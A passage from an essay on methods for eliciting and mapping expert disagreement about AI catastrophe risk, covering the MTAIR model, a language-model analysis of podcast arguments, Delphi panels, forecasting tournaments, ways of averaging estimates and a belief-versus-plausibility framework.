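The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project set out to extend this diagram and turn it into a model that could calculate probabilities. David Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) introduced eight posts about the project, in which the team asked readers to correct the map. The posts covered routes to advanced AI, the speed of progress, safety research and ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

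In a model of this kind, an arrow means the probability of one claim depends on whether another is true. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the first AGI will act like a single agent, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it does and 4% if it doesn't. The model then gives a total risk of 12%. A user who agrees with everything except the first number can replace it with 10%, and the total falls to 5.6%. As with combinations of cruxes, the work grows quickly. A claim that depends on five yes-or-no questions needs 32 conditional probabilities, unless the modeller assumes a simpler rule.

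The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an "initial" software version that can take probability estimates, but getting those estimates from experts was a separate task. In the last of the eight posts, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the project team was still asking readers what would be useful and how to proceed. MTAIR therefore produced a detailed map and the software, but not the expert probabilities that would have made its results informative.

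Better funding might not have been enough to finish the work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, observes that most work on catastrophic risk from AI is still qualitative, and that people dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers. A user who thinks an arrow is wrong can cancel it by entering the same probability for both answers, but one who thinks a claim is missing has to rebuild part of the model, and editing the full MTAIR model required a paid software licence. A later thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, whose preface calls the original team's approach "arduously manual", tries to reduce the labour by converting text into a structured outline of the argument and then into a network of probabilities.

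### Mapping a podcast with language models

Language models can map far more text than a small team could read closely. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) applied them to the Lex Fridman Podcast, which has long interviews with many prominent people on both sides of the AI debate. The December 2025 version used 463 transcripts, and a September 2026 revision extended the collection to episode 493. The guests are not a sample of experts. In the first version, academic researchers and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk, and about 88% were men.

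In the December version, GPT-4.1 divided the transcripts by topic. Two other models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then worked independently, and GPT-4.1 combined their results. The models summarised what each guest said and turned the summaries into chains of reasoning. Each chain had a conclusion and premises, which the models classified as current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or moral judgements. The models also added unstated premises that a chain needed to be coherent.

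The models next paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for the root of each disagreement, a conflict that didn't depend on an earlier one. Causal claims are common in these interviews, so they would often be the root even if the models chose at random. Truong and colleagues therefore compared how often each type of claim was the root with its share of all the premises in the two chains.

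Disagreements about extinction were rooted in causal claims, forecasts and definitions more often than would be expected from how many such claims there were. Guests disagreed mainly about whether advanced AI will develop properties that its designers can't anticipate. On jobs, the main dispute was whether earlier technologies, which destroyed many jobs but created more, are a good guide to AI. Truong and colleagues found no significant disagreement over moral values on either topic.

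The revision analysed 1,943 conclusions and added a third topic, AI companionship and its social effects. Causal claims and forecasts still mattered most on extinction and jobs. Values and definitions seemed to matter more on companionship, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The main test in the first version treated the 1,118 pairs on extinction as independent, although they came from only 69 conclusions. The revised analysis instead repeatedly resampled the conclusions themselves, which allows for each one appearing in many pairs.

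The table gives some of the revision's figures, with percentages rounded.

| Topic | Optimist–pessimist pairs | Conclusions incompatible | Both models found the conflict | Same type, if both found it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extinction | 9,182 | 7,526 (82%) | 74% | 85% |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 869 (37%) | 69% | 83% |
| Companionship | 1,030 | 265 (26%) | 71% | 87% |

On jobs and companionship, most optimists and pessimists were talking about different effects of AI, so one person could have held both views without contradiction.

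### How far to trust the extraction

Two people checked 200 of the revised chains. Neither found any invented content, and they accepted 196 without reservation. An earlier check, on output from November 2025, had raised reservations about 11 of 109. This is good evidence that the models can extract premises. However, one reviewer describes comparing the chains with the summaries, which models had also written, so the check could miss a mistake in a summary.

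The check also didn't cover the steps that matter most for the main finding, in which the models locate and classify the conflicts. The evidence for those steps is that the models often agreed with each other, but two models can make the same mistake. Truong and colleagues cite earlier research by Koçak and others in which language models diagnosed the sources of conflicts nearly as well as people did, but tended to attribute them to causal beliefs too often. Newer models may not have that bias. If they do, the bias would produce part of the pattern the study reports, and comparing roots with the share of premises wouldn't remove it.

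The finding about values has a further problem. In the December version, guests left more than 90% of the moral premises unstated, so the models had to supply them. A model completing a chain about extinction will add that the destruction of humanity is bad, which nobody disputes. Two guests might still disagree about how much medical progress they would give up to make extinction less likely, but the map wouldn't include this unless one of them brought it up. The study therefore supports the claim that guests *argued* about causes more than values, but it is harder to say whether they also differ less over values.

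The interviews with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the fears of extinction implausible, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI, show how much a map can depend on the extraction. In December the models found one root, whether people can control advanced AI through its design, and classified it as factual. In the revision they found three roots in the same two interviews:

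- whether AI will advance gradually enough for safeguards to keep up (forecast)
- whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones (causal)
- whether countermeasures will always emerge, as they have for earlier technologies (factual)

The second map is more useful because researchers could look for evidence on the three newer questions, whereas asking whether people can control AI mostly restates the dispute. But in both of the last two conflicts, LeCun disagrees with Yampolskiy's claim that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. If LeCun conceded that point, both conflicts might disappear, so they could reasonably count as one root. Any ranking of causal against factual disagreements depends on many decisions like this. The obvious way to choose between the maps would be to send both to LeCun and Yampolskiy, but the study's procedure has no step in which guests can correct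 them.

### Claims that only sound alike

Merging is risky even when people do it by hand. Several panelists could write "takeoff will be slow" and mean different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, in which a slow takeoff means that AI takes decades or centuries to go from human level to superintelligence. Another panelist might mean that businesses will take decades to adopt what AI can already do. Someone who expects capabilities to advance much faster than the economy changes could accept the second claim and reject the first, but a merged entry would leave that person with no accurate answer. Cottier and Shah had a similar problem and split sudden progress into two hypotheses, one about the period before AGI and the other about the period after it.

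Conclusions can also sound opposed when they aren't. The podcast study's models marked the economist Paul Krugman and the computer scientist Andrew Ng as disagreeing about jobs. Krugman had said that current automation is not a fundamentally different threat from past changes, and Ng that talk of aligning AGI distracts from problems such as job losses. The models then found no conflict between the two men's premises, because Krugman was discussing the pace of automation and Ng was discussing which problems deserve attention. There were 95 pairs like this across the three topics, which is a good reason to check for conflicting premises before reporting a disagreement.

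A map can represent every argument correctly and still misrepresent why people hold their views. People choose reasons that they expect to persuade an audience, and sometimes think of them after making up their minds. Truong and colleagues assume that their speakers are trying to be coherent, but not that they are sincere. An organiser who can speak to the panel can ask, as in Tomas's case, whether the conclusion would change if the reason were false. If a member abandons three premises without changing their conclusion, the map probably doesn't contain the real source of the belief, which may be something as broad as a general worldview.

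An argument map can also be too large to use. The podcast study found 21,524 conflicts, so its models grouped the chains by the causal process they described, and Truong and colleagues arranged the results by hand under a few questions for each topic. One of the questions on jobs was whether the gains from AI will spread widely or need deliberate policy to do so. The short version that a policymaker would read therefore depends on the researchers' interpretation. For a panel, the organiser could keep the full map as a record and circulate only the ten or so claims that divide members most, with a note of what the short version omits.

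### Language models as assistants

Organisers can use language models for part of the task. Saeri and colleagues say they reviewed and verified all the content that language models had helped to prepare, including summaries of the panel's comments. They also showed members the comments themselves, which was a sensible safeguard because an error in a summary reaches the whole panel at once. However, a summary doesn't record who accepts which claim, so the organisers would still have had to build a map if they wanted one.

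Replacing the panel with language models would be a mistake, because it would hide most of the disagreement that the organiser wants to map. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same survey question. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts give.

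Language models have also helped opposing scientists design experiments. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a dispute about how people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether the error grows when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewer's own community. The models extracted and organised the competing claims, then drafted experiments to test them. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic makeup of the participants' communities.

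Participants overestimated the minority share, especially when the faces belonged to a local minority. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare this with a collaboration without AI help, so the experiments alone may have brought the camps closer. Their question was also one that an experiment could answer soon. A model could draft a test of whether safeguards keep up with AI's abilities, but the opposing camps would first have to agree on a result they could observe before a catastrophe.

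## Choosing a format, and whether maps tell more than averages

Few organisers can run every kind of exercise, and the formats bring out different disagreements. The table compares five formats, using the AI studies as examples. The hours for the two kinds of Delphi are rough estimates.

| | Policy Delphi | Delphi on probabilities | Persuasion tournament | Adversarial collaboration | Argument map |
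|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI example | RAND; Demos Helsinki | MIT | FRI, 2022 | FRI, 2023 | Podcast study |
| People | 24; 29 | 272 | 169 | 22 | No panel needed |
| Hours per person | A few | A few | Spread over four months | 31 or 80 (camp medians) | None for published texts |
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Not essential | No, opponents meet by video | No, if the texts are signed |
| Feedback | Ratings and reasons | Histograms and comments | Teammates' arguments | Direct replies from opponents | Draft map to correct |
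| Incentives | None tied to answers | Credit as co-authors | Prizes for accuracy and persuasion | Hourly pay | None |
| Output | Rated options with reasons | Probability distributions | Forecasts and team rationales | Cruxes and conditional forecasts | Linked claims, and who accepts them |
| Disagreement it best exposes | Values, feasibility, scope of a policy | Size of a risk, unclear definitions | Forecasts and the arguments for them | What evidence would change minds | Disputed or unstated premises |

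For a choice between policies, a policy Delphi is usually the best format to start with, provided that members rate effect, desirability and feasibility separately and can revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons. The panel has to be small enough for members to read them all. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend 5 to 20 experts from different specialities. Belton, Wright and colleagues, in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, placed 252 people in simulated panels of 7 to 19. Even in the largest panels, participants found the work only moderately demanding, similar to how people in other studies rated video games. But the reasons they read were a few sentences long, and AI experts often write far more. An organiser with 200 experts could divide them into groups of about 15 to exchange reasons, then combine the results.

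For a risk estimate, a tournament can reward accuracy if the answers can be checked within a few years. Otherwise, a Delphi that collects full probability distributions is cheaper and loses little. Rowe and Wright cite evidence that experts are better at judging the present than at predicting change. This is a reason to recruit generalist forecasters as well as specialists, and to report the two groups separately.

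An adversarial collaboration suits a dispute between two camps, but it takes a lot of time. If everyone in FRI's project had worked the median hours for their camp, the total would have been about 1,200 hours. It therefore makes sense to run a Delphi first and bring in opponents only for the disputes that remain. Rowe and Wright suggest that three structured rounds are generally enough, and that it would be a mistake to add more to try to force a consensus when people have fundamental reasons for disagreeing.

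### Could opponents settle what the MIT panel left open?

Saeri and colleagues write that their Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" the panel's disagreements, and similarly suggest that adversarial collaboration may resolve some of them. They cite FRI's 2023 collaboration but don't mention, when making this suggestion, that its two camps barely converged.

Some of the MIT panel's disagreements should be easier to settle than FRI's. Panelists who read the financial threshold for a catastrophe differently could probably agree on a definition in one call. Those who disagreed about how much a sector depends on AI could look for data. The study's forecasts also end in 2030, so evidence will arrive much sooner than for a forecast about 2100. A collaboration could clarify the dispute over who is responsible for preventing harm but probably couldn't settle it, because that dispute is mostly about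 values.

The hope is weakest for misalignment and dangerous capabilities, where panelists had no historical record to consult. FRI's camps had much the same dispute, and eight weeks of argument did little to settle it.

FRI is still interested in the format, and Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether it would work better with fewer participants who get on well, a supporting research team, more time, and meetings in person. They also argue that people who disagree a lot probably won't find a single question that brings them much closer, because if it existed they would already disagree less. This doesn't hold for Alice and Bob, who disagreed because they expected different answers to one question. It may still hold for FRI's camps, whose questions included none like that.

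### What would count as success

A map could succeed without bringing anyone closer together. One test is whether participants can state their opponents' views in a form that the opponents accept. FRI's collaboration came closest to passing it, though FRI judged the summaries itself instead of asking the opponents. The 2022 tournament tested whether participants could predict the other group's median, which is a narrower test because a person can correctly predict that superforecasters will say 0.4% without knowing why.

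A good map should also predict what will change people's minds. If somebody says that a reassuring evaluation in 2030 would lower their estimate from 23% to 19%, an organiser can ask them again in 2030. No AI exercise has passed this test yet, mostly because the evidence isn't available. CruxBench compared proposed cruxes with actual changes in market prices, but only for questions that resolved within months. An average can't be tested this way because it doesn't include a prediction about what would change it.

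The most important test is whether decision-makers choose better, and no AI exercise has attempted it. It is hard to design because people who disagree about policy also disagree about which choice was better. An organiser could test an earlier step now by randomly giving some officials a panel's median and spread, and others the map as well. The organiser would then describe a new safeguard to all of them and ask how each panelist would rate it. If officials knew only that Ada and Ben both put the risk at 4%, they couldn't tell which of them would make sacrifices to stop anyone building the system, but with a good map they could.

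None of the AI exercises directly compared maps with averages, and older research on Delphi doesn't provide that comparison either. *BARD* (2020), which describes a Delphi-style method for groups to build networks of linked probabilities, reports that nobody had previously tested Delphi on complex reasoning problems. Researchers have instead tested whether panelists give more accurate answers after seeing reasons than after seeing numbers.

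### Learning from reasons or from numbers

In an experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996, some participants answered the same questions again without feedback, some first saw the group's means and medians, and the rest first saw other people's reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended towards the truth, while the larger changes in the other two groups did not. Rowe and Wright also cite a 1974 study in which panelists who received reasons along with averages judged more accurately than those who received only averages.

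Statistical feedback may add little by itself. In two experiments in the 1980s, feedback that was mostly statistical did no better than asking people to answer again, and possibly did harm. But Dalkey's student panels had improved only when they received feedback, so the evidence is mixed. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) found that telling panelists their percentile in the group was no better than giving the usual median and quartiles, but adding a relevant fact made the answers significantly more accurate. An organiser who can look up a relevant fact between rounds should probably do so before asking for more opinions.

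A more recent result is less encouraging. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports the accuracy of what appear to be the same 252 people whose workload Belton and colleagues measured. Participants made ten yes-or-no forecasts on topics such as trade talks between China and the United States. After each one, they saw other people's answers and reasons, always with a two-to-one majority against them. They changed at most just over one answer in ten, and changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out. Open-minded people changed their answers more often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly more than other people's.

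This shows that reasons can fail to persuade, but not that numbers would have persuaded more people, because no group in the experiment saw only numbers. Participants could also answer only yes or no, so the experiment could not detect small changes of opinion. They came from an online recruitment service, and AI experts might weigh arguments in their own field more carefully or hold more firmly to their first answer.

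Open discussion is riskier than exchanging numbers. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, found that discussion concentrates influence in a few people, which can improve or worsen the group's average depending on how the estimates were distributed beforehand. Exchanging numbers has a fairly stable effect, but it still creates social pressure. In the experiment reported in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants influenced one another substantially even when they were anonymous, saw only a summary of the answers, and were answering a question of pure logic.

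Small group discussions can also produce very accurate estimates. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), the average of four groups' consensus estimates was more accurate than the average of 5,180 individual estimates. The groups met in a laboratory and the individuals were part of a large crowd, so the two sets of people may have differed. But the researchers simulated seven simple rules for combining individual estimates, and none explained the groups' accuracy, which suggests that members did more than average their estimates.

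On balance, the evidence modestly supports feeding back reasons along with numbers. It comes mostly from questions whose answers researchers could check soon afterwards. It also concerns only accuracy, which a panel could improve without learning what divides it, and vice versa.

### The case for an average

Aggregates have a better record than maps, partly because researchers can score them. In the studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed, Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with one tie. They were also more accurate than the simple average of people who never interacted in 12 comparisons and less accurate in two, with two ties. Rowe and Wright admit that the studies' procedures differed so much that they could be seen as testing different techniques. Still, a Delphi's final answer is an average, so these results support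 using an average after people have exchanged information. The median forecast in FRI's tournament, which included AI questions, was also more accurate than the typical individual's.

Some decisions also need a number. A regulator can't apply a threshold such as a 10% chance of catastrophe to a list of cruxes. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of the risk of a $100 billion loss. It pays for itself if the risk is above 10%, and a regulator who declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to buy it. A map could show that experts disagree about whether the safeguard would work, but the regulator would need a probability for that as well.

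### Who is in the room

An average depends on who answers. Suppose all 11 sceptics in FRI's collaboration had given their camp's final median of 0.12%, and all 11 concerned participants had given 20%. The median of all 22 answers would be about 10%, halfway between the camps. Adding one more concerned participant would raise the median to 20%, while adding one more sceptic instead would lower it to 0.12%.

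The mean is steadier, because one more person would move it by less than half a percentage point, but it still depends on the balance of the panel. With 16 sceptics and six concerned participants, it would be 5.5% instead of 10%. The method of averaging matters too. The geometric mean of the odds, which FRI used to find a compromise between two people, would produce a combined probability of 1.7% from the original 22 answers.

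The real forecasts were less neatly divided. The most worried sceptic ended at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%, so the median was 2.2%. It depended entirely on these two most moderate members of the panel, even though one more person at 20% would have raised it only to 2.4%. FRI had also deliberately recruited equal numbers from each side, so neither 2.2% nor 10% is an estimate of what experts in general believe.

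Losing members can change a panel's results, just as inviting different ones can. Belton and colleagues cite research showing that when many people leave a Delphi, those with dissenting views are more likely to go. The final round can then show more agreement than the full panel ever reached. An organiser can guard against both problems by publishing each group's results separately, recalculating the aggregate with different proportions of each group, and comparing the first answers of those who left and those who stayed.

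A map also depends on who takes part, because it will miss objections that only an absent group would have thought of. But an extra sceptic who repeats an argument already on the map only adds a name to that entry.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects to asking for a single probability, rather than to averaging the answers. A single probability combines randomness with ignorance, and Lohn argues that ignorance is the larger part of our uncertainty about AI catastrophe. He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star, and the *plausibility* is 4/6, because four sides could have one. The gap between the two comes from the sides you haven't seen.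 To give a single probability, you have to assume something about those sides. The probability is 1/3 if you assume they resemble the ones you have seen, and 5/12 if you give each an even chance of having a star.

Lohn proposes describing an expert's view of AI risk with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. To convert these to a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two, leaving ignorance out. He then shows that FRI's two camps could have had exactly the same belief in catastrophe at the start, despite their very different probabilities:

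| | Certain of catastrophe (belief) | Certain of none | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

If these figures were right, the camps would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much is unknown. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility, and thinks the camps' arguments suggest that their beliefs did differ. But FRI didn't ask the camps for these figures, so the probabilities it collected can't rule this possibility out. The example also shows how little evidence a probability may rest on. If the concerned camp's certainty of no catastrophe fell from 0.15% to 0.05%, its probability of catastrophe would double to 50%.

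He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

Combining several experts' answers is harder. Lohn warns that treating belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on a probability can fail when experts conflict. Results also depend heavily on how an analyst treats the part of each answer that isn't certainty of catastrophe. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the rest is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that it won't happen, their combined belief is 4.2% under one standard rule. With more experts, the results become absurd. Ten independent experts who are each 15% certain have a combined belief of about 80% if the rest is ignorance, and about one in 34 million if the rest is certainty that catastrophe won't happen.

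AI experts aren't independent, since they read many of the same papers. Lohn offers a method for that case that works more like an average, but he acknowledges that the different rules can give strange and varied results. An organiser should therefore ask experts for all three numbers, because guessing them from a probability could determine the answer.

Lohn says the researchers behind FRI's studies have called for more weight on alternatives to probability, including his. A forecaster could still defend giving a single probability by pointing out that forecasters learn from having their probabilities scored, whereas someone who gives a belief of 0% and a plausibility of 100% can never be wrong. Lohn accepts that analysts have had more practice with probabilities, but replies that his main aim is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

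A forecaster could also point out that someone still has to decide whether to act. If a safeguard is worth buying when the risk is above 4%, a belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 99.85% don't settle whether to buy it. An official who acted on plausibility alone would have to take precautions against anything that nobody had yet found evidence against.

Forecasters can also express ignorance by giving conditional forecasts. Suppose two people both put the risk of catastrophe at 25%. One would move to 60% if a certain test of AI systems went badly and to 5% if it went well, while the other would stay within a point of 25% whatever the result. The first person has shown how much they have to learn and where they could learn it, whereas a wide gap between belief and plausibility shows only that some information is missing. But Lohn's questions are much quicker to ask, so an organiser could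 put them to a whole panel and save the long interviews about cruxes for the members with the widest gaps.
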